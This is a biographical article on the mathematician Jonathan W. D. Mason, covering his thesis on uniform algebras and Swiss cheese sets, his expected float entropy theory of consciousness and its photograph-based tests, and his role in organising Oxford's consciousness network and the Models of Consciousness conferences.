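# Jonathan W. D. Mason: mathematician and organiser of consciousness science at Oxford

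## Mathematical training at Nottingham and posts at Oxford

Jonathan W. D. Mason is a British-trained mathematician who works on the theory of consciousness. He completed a doctorate in pure mathematics at the University of Nottingham in 2012. That year he also published the first version of a mathematical theory of conscious experience, now called expected float entropy minimisation, which he developed while at Oxford's Mathematical Institute. He also helped to organise a research field through an Oxford network, a conference series and the Association for Mathematical Consciousness Science (AMCS). In 2023 he was among the AMCS officers who asked governments and the United Nations to include consciousness research in AI policy.

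Consciousness here means phenomenal consciousness, or subjective experience, such as what it is like to taste coffee or hear a radio. Mathematical consciousness science (MCS) studies it with mathematical models, alongside experiment and philosophy. When the Mathematical Institute announced its consciousness network, Oxford Mathematics listed among the field's questions how to unify consciousness with physics and whether some type of mathematical structure is conscious.

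Mason most often compares his own theory with integrated information theory (IIT), the best-known theory in the field. The neuroscientist Giulio Tononi, who originated IIT, identifies consciousness with the integrated information of a physical system, which is roughly the information in the whole beyond what the parts hold separately. In *Model Unity and the Unity of Consciousness*, Mason (2021) quotes an example from Tononi and two colleagues that seeing the word SONO on a page is a single experience, not an experience of SO added to an experience of NO.

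### The thesis

Mason's doctoral work is in functional analysis, the branch of mathematics that treats whole functions as points in a space. J. F. Feinstein, an expert on Banach algebras, supervised it. Nottingham's repository record for his thesis, *Uniform algebras over complete valued fields*, also lists J. K. Langley as a supervisor, though Mason thanks only Feinstein in that role. The EPSRC, the British research council for engineering and the physical sciences, funded him.

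A uniform algebra is a set of continuous complex-valued functions on a compact space X, such as the closed unit disc in the complex plane. Adding, multiplying or scaling its members always gives another member. It contains the constants and the limit of every convergent sequence of its members, where the distance between two functions is the largest absolute value of their difference. It also separates points, meaning that for any two different points of X, some function in the algebra takes different values there. The standard example is the disc algebra, which consists of the functions continuous on the closed disc and analytic inside it. It is far smaller than C(X), the set of all continuous complex-valued functions on the disc, since it contains the function z but not the complex conjugate of z.

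Mason (2012), in *Uniform Algebras Over Complete Valued Fields*, asked what happens to this when another complete valued field replaces the complex numbers. A valued field is a number system with a notion of size |a| for which |ab| = |a||b|, and it is complete when every sequence whose terms get arbitrarily close to one another has a limit in the system. Up to isomorphism, only two complete valued fields, the real and the complex numbers, are "Archimedean", with sizes that behave in the familiar way. All the others obey a stronger rule, |a − b| ≤ max(|a|, |b|), so sums of small numbers stay small. In the 5-adic numbers, for example, a whole number is small when a high power of 5 divides it, so |5| = 1/5 and |25| = 1/25, and the series 3 + 2·5 + 2·5² + 2·5³ + … converges to 1/2.

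Simply replacing the complex numbers with another field yields almost nothing new, as Mason (2010) explains in *A Survey of Non-Complex Analogs of Uniform Algebras*. Non-Archimedean fields are totally disconnected, meaning that their only connected subsets are single points. Continuous functions send connected sets to connected sets, so a continuous function from X to such a field is constant on every connected piece of X. These functions can therefore separate points only if X is also totally disconnected. In that case, Irving Kaplansky's non-Archimedean version of the Stone–Weierstrass theorem shows that any algebra of continuous functions that contains the constants and separates points can approximate every continuous function arbitrarily closely. If the algebra also contains its own limits, it must be the whole of C(X), so there are no smaller examples to study. The real Stone–Weierstrass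 theorem rules out smaller algebras of real-valued functions in the same way. The complex version also requires the algebra to contain the conjugate of each of its members, which leaves room for smaller examples such as the disc algebra, which does not meet this condition.

S. H. Kulkarni and B. V. Limaye found a way around this for the real numbers in 1981. They used complex-valued functions but allowed only real scalars. They fixed a symmetry τ of X that is its own inverse, and kept only the functions for which f(τ(x)) is the conjugate of f(x). If X is the disc and τ is conjugation, the analytic functions that satisfy this condition are the limits of polynomials with real coefficients, and they form a proper and interesting algebra. Mason's "basic function algebras" extend this construction to every complete valued field F. The functions take values in a larger field L, and conjugation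 is replaced by a Galois automorphism g, a symmetry of L that leaves every element of F unchanged. The condition becomes f(τ(x)) = g(f(x)).

The survey works through an example using the 5-adic numbers, which contain no square root of 2 because the squares of 1, 2, 3 and 4 leave remainders of 1 or 4 on division by 5. Adjoining √2 gives a larger field, with a map g that exchanges √2 and −√2. If τ is g itself on the unit ball of this field, every power series in the algebra has 5-adic coefficients, just as those in the real disc algebra have real coefficients. If τ instead exchanges the numbers of size 1 with those of size 1/5, those of size 1/25 with those of size 1/125, and so on, the only power series in the algebra are constants, whereas every function in the disc algebra has a power series. Mason gives an example of this kind a prominent place in the thesis.

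His main result is a representation theorem. Let F be a locally compact complete valued field with a nontrivial valuation, and let A be a commutative Banach algebra over F (a complete normed algebra) with a unit, in which ‖a²‖ = ‖a‖². If A also has what Mason calls finite basic dimension, then it is isomorphic, with distances preserved, to a subalgebra of a basic function algebra. This was already known over the real and complex numbers, where the finite basic dimension condition holds automatically. That follows from the Gelfand–Mazur theorem, which implies that the quotient of a commutative complex Banach algebra by a maximal ideal is always the complex numbers. The result is new for non-Archimedean fields, where the condition is a real restriction because the quotient can be a much larger field, even one of infinite dimension over F.

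A smaller result is that each basic function algebra has a lattice of extensions that reflects the fields lying between F and L. Another is that some have a "residue algebra" that is also a basic function algebra. The residue algebra is formed by treating functions as equal when their difference has size less than 1. To prove the second result, Mason needed a fact about Galois automorphisms that he says "is probably known to certain number theorists". The last chapter sketches how the theory might extend to functions whose values do not commute, following work by Krzysztof Jarosz with Hamilton's quaternions.

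### Swiss cheeses

The part of the thesis that other authors are known to have taken up stays with the complex numbers. It concerns Swiss cheese sets, which are formed by removing a sequence of open discs from a closed disc. Alice Roth introduced these sets in 1938 to give an example of a compact set X with no interior on which some continuous functions cannot be approximated by rational functions. The functions that can be approximated by rational functions without poles on X form a uniform algebra, R(X), and choosing the holes carefully can give R(X) many unusual properties. *Swiss Cheeses and Their Applications* (Feinstein, Morley and Yang, 2014) collects many such constructions.

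The holes may overlap or extend past the edge of the big disc, which can leave a set with isolated points. A Swiss cheese is "classical" when the radii of its holes have a finite sum and the closures of the holes do not touch one another or the outside of the big disc. Any two points z and w of a classical Swiss cheese set can be joined by a path in the set of length at most π|z − w|, so the set has no isolated points.

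Feinstein and Heath (2010) proved a "classicalisation" theorem in *Swiss cheeses, rational approximation and universal plane curves*. Let δ be the radius of the big disc minus the sum of the radii of the holes. If δ > 0, the Swiss cheese set contains a classical Swiss cheese set whose δ is at least as large. Shrinking the set this way preserves several properties that analysts care about. For instance, if R(X) is regular, meaning it contains enough functions to tell any closed set from any point outside it, then so is the algebra on the smaller set.

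Feinstein and Heath used "allocation maps", which assign the discs of one cheese to the discs of another that cover them. They ordered these maps, used Zorn's lemma to get a maximal one, and showed that if no classical cheese of the right kind existed, they could build a higher one, contradicting maximality. Mason (2010), in *An inductive proof of the Feinstein-Heath Swiss cheese "classicalisation" theorem*, repeatedly applied the construction from the last step of that argument.

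He numbers the holes 1, 2, 3 and so on, and gives the number 0 to the region outside the big disc. If the cheese is not classical, he finds the first pair n < m, in dictionary order, for which the closures of regions n and m meet.

- If n is not 0, replace the two holes with one hole that covers both. Its radius need not exceed the sum of the old radii. (If the centres are a distance d apart and neither disc contains the other, the smallest covering disc has radius (d + r₁ + r₂)/2, and d is at most r₁ + r₂ because the discs meet.)
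- If n is 0, hole m has reached the rim. Replace the big disc with a smaller one inside it that misses the hole, at a cost in radius no greater than the radius of the hole.

In either case, the enlarged region keeps the number n, and the number m drops out. The remaining set is no bigger than before, and δ has not decreased.

This process soon ends if there are finitely many holes, but with infinitely many it may not end after any finite number of steps, so Mason needs transfinite induction. He numbers the stages with ordinals, which continue the counting numbers past infinity. After all the finite stages comes stage ω, then ω + 1, and so on. At a limit stage such as ω, he keeps the numbers that have survived every earlier stage and gives each the union of all the discs assigned to it at those stages. Those discs are nested and their radii are bounded, so the union is again a disc. No removed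 point returns to the set, because when a hole loses its number, a region with a smaller number absorbs it, and a whole number can decrease only finitely often.

The process must also stop. Each step that changes the cheese uses up a whole number, and there are only countably many of those, while uncountably many stages precede ω₁, the first uncountable ordinal. So at some countable stage a step leaves the cheese unchanged, which means the cheese is classical.

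Feinstein and colleagues compare this argument with the original and with a third proof of their own. *Abstract Swiss Cheese Space and the Classicalisation of Swiss Cheeses* (2015) gives the third proof. It treats a cheese as a sequence of centres and radii, and therefore as a point in a topological space, and derives the theorem from the topology of that space. They also prove a version for rings instead of discs. Their survey includes an inductive proof of a weaker theorem, in which the edges of the holes may touch. That induction finishes at the first infinite ordinal, whereas Mason's argument is only guaranteed to finish at some countable stage. His supervisor and two co-authors therefore read and used his proof, but this is not much evidence of wider influence.

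### From algebras to consciousness

The title page of Mason's thesis is dated March 2012, and the Nottingham repository added the thesis on 27 September. Also in March, Mason posted his first paper on consciousness to the preprint server arXiv. *Consciousness and the structuring property of typical data* (Mason, 2012) proposes that a brain state gets its content from relations defined by the brain's typical states. The paper uses binary relations, tables and a little graph theory, but no uniform algebras. The journal *Complexity* published it online before the end of the year.

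He gives a scientific reason for taking up the subject. Neuroscientists had been collecting neural correlates of consciousness, the patterns of brain activity that accompany particular experiences, and he thought these provided an empirical base but not a theoretical one. He compares the difference to that between astronomical tables and Newtonian mechanics. He gives no personal reason for turning to the brain so soon after his work on p-adic algebras.

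The mathematics and the consciousness papers are almost certainly by the same person, though the name varies. The thesis is by "Jonathan W. Mason" and the Mathematics Genealogy Project has "Jonathan William Mason", while the Swiss cheese paper and the consciousness papers add a D. But in the thesis Mason presents the Swiss cheese proof of "J. W. Mason" as his own, and the Swiss cheese paper gives a Nottingham e-mail address containing the initials jwdm. In one of the consciousness papers he thanks Nottingham's School of Mathematical Sciences for the use of its facilities after his PhD, while he was still registered as a student. He could be confused with two other Masons in mathematics at Oxford. Lionel J. Mason, whom Oxford Mathematics lists as a professor and a tutorial fellow of St Peter's College, works in geometry and mathematical physics. John Mason, an honorary research fellow at Linacre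 College according to the University of Oxford, spent 40 years at the Open University supporting the teaching of mathematics.

### The Oxford affiliation

Mason's 2012 consciousness paper lists a personal e-mail address under his name and no university. Oxford first appears on the 2015 text of his second, *Quasi-Conscious Multivariate Systems*, which gives his address as the Mathematical Institute, so he must have arrived between the two. On 1 February 2016 Oxford Mathematics ran a news item on that article, calling him "Oxford Mathematician Dr Jonathan Mason" without giving a job title.

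The same affiliation then recurs for seven years. *From Learning to Consciousness* (Mason, 2019) gives it with an institute e-mail address and an Oxford telephone number, which suggests that he had some formal standing there. He used it again that September for his conference talk, *Expected Float Entropy Minimisation*. In May 2021 the Oxford Mathematics of Consciousness and Applications Network (OMCAN) listed him at the institute for an online discussion, *Building a bright future for Mathematical Consciousness Science*, alongside the professors Pete Grindrod and Kobi Kremnitzer. His October 2021 paper, *Model Unity*, also names the institute.

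The latest dated record of Mason's affiliation comes from a symposium in Oxford on 6 December 2022 in honour of the climate physicist Tim Palmer. Mason spoke there on the closing chapters of Palmer's book *The Primacy of Doubt*, and the written summary, *Human creativity, free will and consciousness*, lists the Mathematical Institute under his name. An undated OMCAN page describes him as the "network champion", which is a role in the network and not evidence of employment.

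No source gives his job title at the institute, his start date or his present post. His academic by-lines do not show whether he held a salaried position, a visiting one or a looser association. In December 2023 *Nature* called him "a mathematician based in Oxford", which could mean only that he lives in the city.

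## His theory of how a brain defines the content of experience

Mason began in 2012 by asking what gives a brain state its content. He thought a brain state on its own is "almost meaningless". Neural correlates do not solve the problem, because researchers find them by matching brain activity with what people were looking at or said they saw. Nothing inside the brain does this matching. So Mason wanted a theory in which the brain alone determines the content, without any prior knowledge of what stimulates the senses.

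Vision shows why this is hard, because the physical layout of the neurons cannot explain the geometry of what people see. The map from the retina to the primary visual cortex is roughly logarithmic, which badly distorts distances, and the two halves of each retina send signals to different sides of the brain. Yet people see one seamless, undistorted scene.

Mason introduces his solution with a library of compact discs that all have the same layout of bit positions. A "player" is an order in which to read the bits. One of the discs produces Beethoven on the standard player but might produce Mozart or white noise on another, so the disc alone does not determine the music. If every disc in the library has to produce highly structured sound, though, each disc rules out many players, and a large enough library might leave only one (or two, since the same order also works backwards). The library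 as a whole would then determine that the disc is a recording of Beethoven.

The brain's typical states correspond to the library. Learning strengthens some connections between neurons and weakens others, so a brain enters some states far more often than others. The relationships that these typical states determine correspond to the player.

### Expected float entropy

In 2012 Mason mostly used yes-or-no relationships between neurons. In his 2015 paper, Mason allowed relationships to vary in strength and added relationships between the states that a neuron can be in. The definition has these ingredients:

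- S is a finite set of n nodes. A node can be a neuron or a group of neurons.
- V is the set of m states that a node can be in, such as different firing rates. A state of the whole system is a map f from S to V, so there are mⁿ of them.
- P(f) is the probability of finding the system in state f.
- R gives each pair of nodes a weight from 0 to 1 for how strongly they are related, and U does the same for each pair of node states. Both are symmetric, and anything has weight 1 with itself. The pair R, U is a relational model.

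Any state f produces a relation between the nodes, U∘f. Its value for nodes a and b is U(f(a), f(b)), which is how strongly U relates their states. The state fits the model well if this relation is close to R, so that strongly related nodes are in similar states and weakly related nodes are in different ones. Mason measures the misfit by a distance d(R, U∘f), normally the sum of the absolute differences between the two relations over all pairs of nodes.

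The float entropy of f is the logarithm of the number of states g that fit at least as well as f does:

fe(R, U, f) = log₂ #{g : d(R, U∘g) ≤ d(R, U∘f)}

Expected float entropy (EFE) is the average of this over the states of the system, weighted by probability:

efe(R, U, P) = Σ P(f) fe(R, U, f)

EFE is low when the system's common states fit the model better than nearly all other states do. Mason proposes that the relationships a system "defines" are the R and U that minimise EFE. This minimum follows from the system's probabilities, and he does not suppose that the brain calculates it.

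In vision, he intends R to give the geometry of the visual field, with nearby points strongly related, and U to give the similarity of colours, so that blue, for example, is more like turquoise than like red. A model that fully related everything to everything would be unsuitable, because every state would fit it equally well and EFE would be at its maximum.

The following example, which does not come from Mason, has three nodes a, b and c, each in state 0 or 1. U relates only equal values, and R takes only the values 0 and 1. The system is in 001 or 110 with total probability 0.9, and the other six states share the remaining 0.1 equally.

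Suppose that R relates only a and b. Only the states 001 and 110 fit perfectly, because in them a and b agree and c differs from both. Each of these two states therefore has a float entropy of log₂ 2 = 1 bit. The other six fit equally badly, so each has a float entropy of log₂ 8 = 3 bits. EFE is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.2 bits.

If R instead relates all three nodes, 000 and 111 fit perfectly, and the other six states, including the two common ones, fit equally badly. Since 000 and 111 have a total probability of 1/30, EFE is (1/30) × 1 + (29/30) × 3, or about 2.93 bits.

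There are eight possible choices of R, and the second best scores about 2.60 bits, so the system clearly "defines" the a–b relation. If all eight states were equally likely, four choices of R would tie at 2.5 bits and the system would not define any one of them.

### Tests on photographs

Mason has tested the theory on digital photographs, treating the pixels as nodes and their shades as node states. He tries to recover from the pixel values alone which pixels are neighbours and which shades are similar.

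Photographs are suitable because abrupt edges are fairly rare in them. If n edges cross a line of length l at random places, the chance that at least one falls between two points a distance d apart is 1 − (1 − d/l)ⁿ. With five edges, the chance is about 5% for points separated by a hundredth of the line and 97% for points separated by half of it. Neighbouring points therefore usually have the same shade.

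In 2012 Mason tried this with 105 photographs of everyday scenes and a five-by-five grid of pixels. The relation came closer to the true grid as he added photographs, but only for certain combinations of grid spacing and number of brightness classes, so these settings needed some tuning.

In a better test in 2015, Mason took five pixels from each of 200 photographs in four shades of grey, which gives 4⁵ = 1,024 possible states. Starting with every weight at one half, a search program found a model with an EFE of 4.92 bits, compared with an average of about 9.2 for models chosen at random. In that model's R, all pairs of neighbouring pixels had weights above 0.9 and all other pairs had lower weights. In its U, the four shades were in the right order, with a weight of only 0.004 between black and white.

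He then replaced the photographs with 200 randomly chosen states. The best model the program found was only 0.62 bits better than average, compared with 4.26 for the photographs, and a second random set gave a very different model. When he used each of the 1,024 states exactly once, so many models tied that the program stopped in its first round. These controls are good evidence that the structure came from the photographs and not from the method.

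The colour test was weaker. With nine mixtures of red and green, five pixels have 59,049 possible states, too many for the search program, so Mason guessed two versions of U for 600 photographs and compared them. The obvious guess scored 7.98 bits. The better one scored 7.29 bits and treated colours as most alike when their red and green values rise or fall together, which puts pure red far from pure green. The version of U with the lowest possible score could differ from both.

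In 2019 Mason tested EFE minimisation as a way of learning associations. He used nine pixels from each of 400 training photographs, but solved the problem for only five of the pixels and extended the answer to the rest by symmetry, so he built some knowledge of the grid into the model by hand. He then deleted four of the nine pixels from each of 200 new photographs and chose the completion with the lowest float entropy from the 256 possible. On average this got 2.65 of the four missing pixels right, compared with 1.4 for filling in each pixel's most common shade and 1 for guessing. It got all four right in 35% of the photographs.

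He also compared it with a neural network built with MATLAB's fitting tool. Out of nine pixels, including the five that were never missing, the network got 8.13 right on average and Mason's method got 7.65. The network had an advantage because its score includes the 400 photographs used to train it, while Mason's score covers only new photographs. However, the network also had the harder task of reproducing the five known pixels, which Mason's method just keeps. EFE minimisation evidently picks up real structure in images, using only 42 weights.

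All of Mason's tests use photographs, so they do not show that the theory is true of brains. He has suggested applying the method to brain scans of the visual cortex, to see whether it recovers the geometry of the visual field rather than the layout of the cortex. He expects difficulties because such scans are coarse and measure blood flow rather than the states of neurons.

### The fundamental postulate and model unity

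In 2021 Mason stated the idea behind the theory as "the fundamental postulate of EFE minimisation". According to this postulate, if consciousness is an interpretation of a system's states, then out of infinitely many possible interpretations it is one with minimum expected entropy. This gives an experience "free of unnecessary discontinuities" that still shows the regularities of the system's probable states. Because the entropy is an expected value, the interpretation suits the system's usual states best and stays the same from one state to the next. For example, the geometry of the visual field does not rearrange itself to make a Jackson Pollock painting look smoother.

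The same paper introduces model unity, which concerns whether one relational model should cover a whole system. Divide the nodes into two or more groups, find the lowest EFE for each group separately, and add these up. Then subtract the lowest EFE for the system as a whole. M(P) is the smallest result over all the ways of dividing the system:

M(P) = min [Σ efe(groups) − efe(whole)]

The system has model unity if M(P) ≥ 0, meaning that no set of separate models does better than a single model.

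Mason's main example is a system made up of two people, Alice and Bob. He would like a measure that could settle whether they would still have separate experiences if one or two synapses, or several million, connected their brains. The answer would be much less obvious than it is for unconnected brains, where a theory seems unnecessary.

He ran four tests, each using six pixels in two rows of three, with four shades of grey. There are 202 ways to divide six pixels into groups.

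| System | Lowest EFE with one model | Lowest EFE when divided | M |
|---|---|---|---|
| All six pixels from the same photograph | 5.532 | 5.973 | 0.441 |
| Alice and Bob: two independent rows | 6.608 | 6.062 | −0.545 |
| Rows from two different photographs | 6.732 | 6.140 | −0.592 |
| The same, with one row's shades relabelled | 7.311 | 6.140 | −1.170 |

For Alice and Bob, he paired each of 200 observations of the top row with each of 200 observations of the bottom row, giving 40,000 combinations, so that knowing one row gives no information about the other. The best division put Alice's three pixels in one group and Bob's in the other, and each group had model unity. Rows from different photographs stand for parts of one brain whose activity does not fit together well. Relabelling the shades of one row, which stands for the difference between sight and hearing, has no effect on the separate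 models but makes a single model fit much worse.

All four results match intuition. Mason calls them preliminary, notes that they use no brain data, and accepts that the definition may have to change. One reason for caution is that M depends on the system's size. His earlier trials with four nodes usually gave model unity whatever the system, because the groups were too small for separate models to work well. Six nodes were enough to fix this, but it is unclear what would happen with many more.

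Another difficulty is that people do see and hear things together. Mason agrees with the philosopher Wanja Wiese that sights and sounds are joined less seamlessly than the two halves of the visual field. He suggests that further relational models, between objects and sounds for example, could unify them at a higher level. He has defined a version of EFE with more than two relations for this purpose, but says little work has been done on it.

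### Limits of the theory

The tests use systems far smaller than a brain. Computing one EFE value means checking all mⁿ states. Mason estimates the time in seconds as roughly C × (number of observations) × mⁿ, where C is typically around 10⁻⁶ or 10⁻⁷. For 25 pixels, four shades and 400 photographs, a single value would take over a thousand years, and some of his 2021 searches needed more than 30 million values. He says that many processors can share the work and that machine learning could provide faster substitutes for EFE. But when he tried several substitutes in 2021, including one closely related to Shannon entropy, none worked well enough.

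The result also depends on the choice of distance. Mason repeated the five-pixel test using the largest single difference between two relations instead of the sum of the differences. The search gave the same ordering of greys but a somewhat different R. The original model had a lower score even with the new distance (5.27 bits against 5.31), so the search had missed the minimum. Mason argues that many distances give similar results, and that the distance determines what the weights mean. He admits that "pathological" distances would change the solutions a lot, and he leaves a principled way of choosing to future work.

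A similar choice arises about what to count as a node. Mason regrouped the nodes in seven photographic systems and found that the best model always stood out more clearly with the original grouping. This suggests that a system might also determine its own nodes, although the original grouping did not give the lowest EFE in every case.

A more basic limit is that the theory determines content only up to "relationship isomorphism". If a one-to-one swap preserves all the relationships, the theory cannot distinguish the two versions. In the three-node example, exchanging 0 and 1 everywhere leaves all the relationships unchanged, so the model gives no reason to call one dark and the other bright. The classic case is John Locke's inverted spectrum: if inverting the colours preserved all their similarities, two people could agree on which colours look alike and still experience them differently.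 So EFE could explain why red looks more like orange than like green, but not why red looks the way it does.

In 2012 Mason listed the experience of red as an open question. In 2019 he hypothesised that one brain gives rise to several versions of a person's consciousness, which see different colours and are unaware of one another. If this is right, he says, a theory up to isomorphism may be the best that science can do. But he also says that the effects would be unobservable, so it is hard to see what could count as evidence for the hypothesis.

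The theory also leaves open which systems are conscious. Its postulate covers what an experience would contain, and leaves room for other requirements that a system may have to meet to have one. This matters because a folder of photographs has a well-defined relational model but presumably no experience. Mason therefore requires the probabilities to be inherent in the system. A brain's own connections make it favour some states, whereas an observer who stacks compact discs has only grouped them from outside. He gives no test for when probabilities are inherent. He suggests one necessary condition, that the best model must score far better than most others, and random systems fail it.

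### Comparison with integrated information theory

Mason compared his theory with IIT at length in 2015. IIT then had five axioms about experience: existence, composition, information, integration and exclusion. Mason wanted to add a sixth, that consciousness is "awash with underlying relationships".

Tononi and Mason give different reasons why a camera's sensor chip is not conscious. Tononi's example is a chip with a million photodiodes and a vast number of possible states. It lacks integration because cutting it into separate photodiodes would not affect the pictures. Mason argues that light drives the photodiodes, which have no bias of their own. If the chip defines a probability distribution at all, he says, it is uniform, so no relational model stands out. Yet his own test photographs came from digital cameras, and their states were far from uniform. His argument therefore depends on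 the idea of inherent probabilities, which he has not made precise. IIT has a definite procedure here, which is to measure how much causal information is lost when connections are cut.

Like the measures of integration in IIT, M compares a whole with its parts. But Mason leaves all the connections in place and asks only whether one relational model or several would fit the system better. He takes his results as evidence that a useful theory need not put causation at its centre. He thinks IIT "may have its emphasis in the wrong place", though he leaves the full argument for another article.

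IIT now gives relations a much larger role. In *Consciousness as Intrinsic Structure*, Grasso, Hendren and Tononi (2026) describe an experience as a structure of distinctions and the relations that bind them. Extended space, for instance, consists of "spots" that include, connect with and fuse with one another. Mason's 2015 complaint therefore applies less to the current version of IIT. The two theories still differ on causation, because in IIT each of these relations must correspond to a causal relation in the system, whereas EFE uses only the probabilities of the system's states.

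### Reception

The most detailed outside discussion of EFE is in Johannes Kleiner's *Mathematical Models of Consciousness* (2019), which uses it as one of four example theories. The others are IIT, a theory of interacting conscious agents, and global workspace theory, in which information becomes conscious when it is made available across the brain. Kleiner thinks global workspace theory has a large gap concerning how the state of the workspace relates to experience, and he presents EFE as a proposal about questions of this kind.

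His main doubt is about moving from photographs to brains. In a photograph, U relates colours and R relates pixels. In the visual cortex, U relates the states of neurons and R relates the neurons, so it is "somewhat unclear" why U should explain the similarity of blue and turquoise. This is a serious objection, and the photograph tests cannot resolve it. Kleiner gets round it by assuming that whatever R and U relate are aspects of experience, but this is an extra assumption that the minimisation does not provide.

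Kleiner also remarks that Mason's 2015 paper does not discuss whether the minimum exists or is unique. This is a little harsh, because a finite system has only finitely many possible EFE values, so one of them must be the lowest. Mason also says that many models can share it, which is why he claims to fix the relationships only "up to a certain resolution". Kleiner adds that if exchanging some nodes or node states leaves all the probabilities unchanged, then making the same exchange in a best model gives another best model. In such symmetric cases, the relations may not be enough to pick out individual qualities of experience. Kleiner concludes that EFE is "an interesting approach" that might complement the global workspace theory, and that it may need extending to address why there is experience at all.

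EFE has many competitors. *Mathematical Approaches in the Scientific Study of Consciousness*, a more recent preprint, counts at least 39 published scientific theories of consciousness, using a list that Mason compiled. It attributes much of this variety to the lack of constraints on proposing a new theory. Mason's 2021 paper appears to be his latest on EFE, and the theory does not seem to have been tested on brain recordings since.

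## Building a research field: the Oxford network, the conferences and the association

Mason wrote his main papers on consciousness alone. What he has done with other people is mostly organising.

### The Oxford network

The Oxford Mathematical Institute (2018) announced the Oxford Mathematics of Consciousness and Applications Network (OMCAN) on 15 August 2018. A launch event followed on 19 September, where researchers could introduce their interests with up to three slides each. Oxford's Mathematical, Physical and Life Sciences Division provided seed funding. According to OMCAN, Kobi (Yakov) Kremnitzer is the principal investigator and Mason is the "network champion", a title it does not define. Academics, postdocs and doctoral students at Oxford can join, and the network often invites alumni and outside researchers.

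Kremnitzer is a pure mathematician who came to the subject through IIT. He told Colin Stuart in *The Math of Consciousness* (2022) that he was amazed that it gave precise mathematical definitions of consciousness and experience. He uses it to work on the measurement problem in quantum physics. A quantum system can be in a combination of several states until it "collapses" into one of them, and some physicists think that collapse happens faster in systems with more mass. Kremnitzer's model replaces mass with a measure of integrated information, so that the more conscious a system is, the faster it collapses. The model predicts a little extra heat, which physicists could look for. It also implies that large quantum computers will never work, because they would have enough integrated information to cause their own collapse.

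Pete Grindrod, another professor at the institute, simulates the cortex and looks for internal states that might correspond to feelings. In 2019 he wanted to model up to ten billion neurons individually. By 2022 he was treating each column of about 10,000 neurons as a single "clock" with roughly ten dimensions, which reduces ten billion neurons to a million clocks. He had suggested running the earlier simulations on SpiNNaker, a brain-inspired computer at Manchester. SpiNNaker was the subject of Steve Furber's inaugural lecture for OMCAN in November 2018.

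These projects have little in common with each other or with Mason's EFE minimisation beyond using mathematics, but the network gave them a shared platform. In May 2021, the three men each had a 15-minute slot at OMCAN's invitation-only online event, *Building a bright future for Mathematical Consciousness Science*. Marcus du Sautoy, Oxford's professor for the public understanding of science, chaired it. Mason asked in his talk whether mathematics can model the unity of consciousness, five months before he published his paper on model unity. Other events on OMCAN's list covered sleep, anaesthesia and artificial consciousness, and included a screening of *In Silico*, a documentary about the Human Brain Project.

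On 7 July 2023 the network held a free one-day workshop for people in the field and curious mathematicians and physicists from outside it. OMCAN's *Mathematics of Consciousness Workshop* lists ten challenges, some of which the organisers planned to explore.

The first challenge, and the closest to Mason's own work, is to work out the shapes of perceptual spaces using computational algebraic topology. It starts from the idea that experience is full of relationships, such as similarities between colours, which give each kind of perception a shape. Hues, for example, form a loop, because small steps lead from red through yellow, green, blue and purple back to red. Computational algebraic topology can find features, such as loops and holes, that remain when a shape is stretched or bent.

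Another challenge is to go beyond IIT. Claude Shannon's measure of information has a single short formula, −Σ p log₂ p, which mathematicians use in many fields. Integrated information has no such formula, and its definition rests largely on empirical and philosophical considerations. The organisers wanted a properly mathematical account that would improve IIT and be useful elsewhere.

A third challenge is testing theories. The organisers wanted a mathematical framework for deriving predictions that could prove a theory wrong or, failing that, one for Bayesian confirmation. In Bayesian confirmation, evidence makes a theory more probable if it is more likely to be found when the theory is true than when it is false.

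The other seven include combining brain data from different scales, simulating whole brains, and studying theories that place consciousness in electromagnetic fields or quantum events. The last two, improving AI and designing new kinds of processor, concern possible uses of the research more than consciousness itself.

### Two grants and a planned centre

The Foundational Questions Institute (FQXi), which funds research on basic questions in physics, supported this work with two grants. The first funded a conference series. Ian Durham, a physicist at Saint Anselm College in New Hampshire, led the project, with Johannes Kleiner, Kremnitzer and Mason as co-investigators. According to the summary in FQXi's *Models of Consciousness*, mathematicians and physicists interested in consciousness had mostly worked "in isolation and outside of the academic mainstream". The four men hoped that regular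 meetings would eventually produce a recognised research area within mathematics and physics.

The second grant, in 2020, went to Kremnitzer for "pump priming" a Centre for Mathematical Approaches to Consciousness at Oxford, with a contribution from the Fetzer Franklin Fund. The network had wanted a centre since at least 2019, when OMCAN convened a committee to find external funding within three years and, in the longer term, money for a centre. FQXi's *Pump priming for a new Centre for Mathematical Approaches to Consciousness* describes a plan to model consciousness at every scale from quantum mechanics to the whole brain. The methods include EFE minimisation, versions of IIT and network theory, so Mason's theory was part of the plan even though only Kremnitzer is listed as a grant holder.

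The centre almost certainly never opened. Stuart puts Kremnitzer's FQXi grant at just over $195,000, which would cover little of the cost of the postdocs and professorships he wanted. In March 2022 Kremnitzer was still "looking for funding to turn this into a formal center". The Bamberg Mathematical Consciousness Science Initiative (BAMΞ) wrote in 2025 that the field still lacked "a dedicated institutional home", and said that it hoped to become one. BAMΞ, where Kleiner works, runs "sprints" of about two months on a single topic, with workshops, talks and visiting researchers, and is probably the nearest thing the field now has to a centre.

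### The Models of Consciousness conferences

The conference series has done better. It has moved from Oxford to other universities, and Mason was still helping to organise it in 2026.

| Meeting | Place and date | Mason's documented part |
|---|---|---|
| MoC1 | Oxford, 9–12 September 2019 | Member of the conference team; invited talk on EFE minimisation |
| MoC2 | Online, September 2021 | Not known |
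| MoC3 | Stanford, 5–9 September 2022 | Led the organising; talk on model unity |
| MoC4 | Oxford, 2023 | Not known |
| MoC5 | Bamberg, 2024 | Not known |
| MoC6 | Sapporo, 30 September–4 October 2025 | Organising committee |
| MoC7 | Copenhagen, 12–16 October 2026 | Organising committee |

Kleiner led the work on the first meeting. According to his invitation, *Conference Models of Consciousness, Mathematical Institute, University of Oxford*, one goal was to uncover the formal structures beneath existing theories, so that researchers could compare, generalise and test them. The other was to create a network of people working on the subject.

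OMCAN's *Models of Consciousness* (2019), the conference booklet, lists a team of six: Mason, Kleiner, Kremnitzer, Durham, Robin Lorenz (then a doctoral student in computer science at Oxford) and Robert Prentner of the University of California, Irvine. Mason and the physicist Roger Penrose each had an hour to speak. Penrose argued that conscious understanding is essentially different from computation. Participants could use a website to propose questions for the eight discussion sessions and vote on other people's questions.

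Mason then edited *Models of Consciousness*, a special issue of the journal *Entropy*, with Durham, Kleiner, Kremnitzer and Prentner. Authors had to specify what they meant by consciousness and write for anyone with a master's degree in mathematics or theoretical physics. The editors would not accept papers that "merely gesture at some general mathematical structure". Mason's entry among the editors lists his interests as spaces and algebras of functions, the subject of his doctorate, and theories of consciousness involving relationships.

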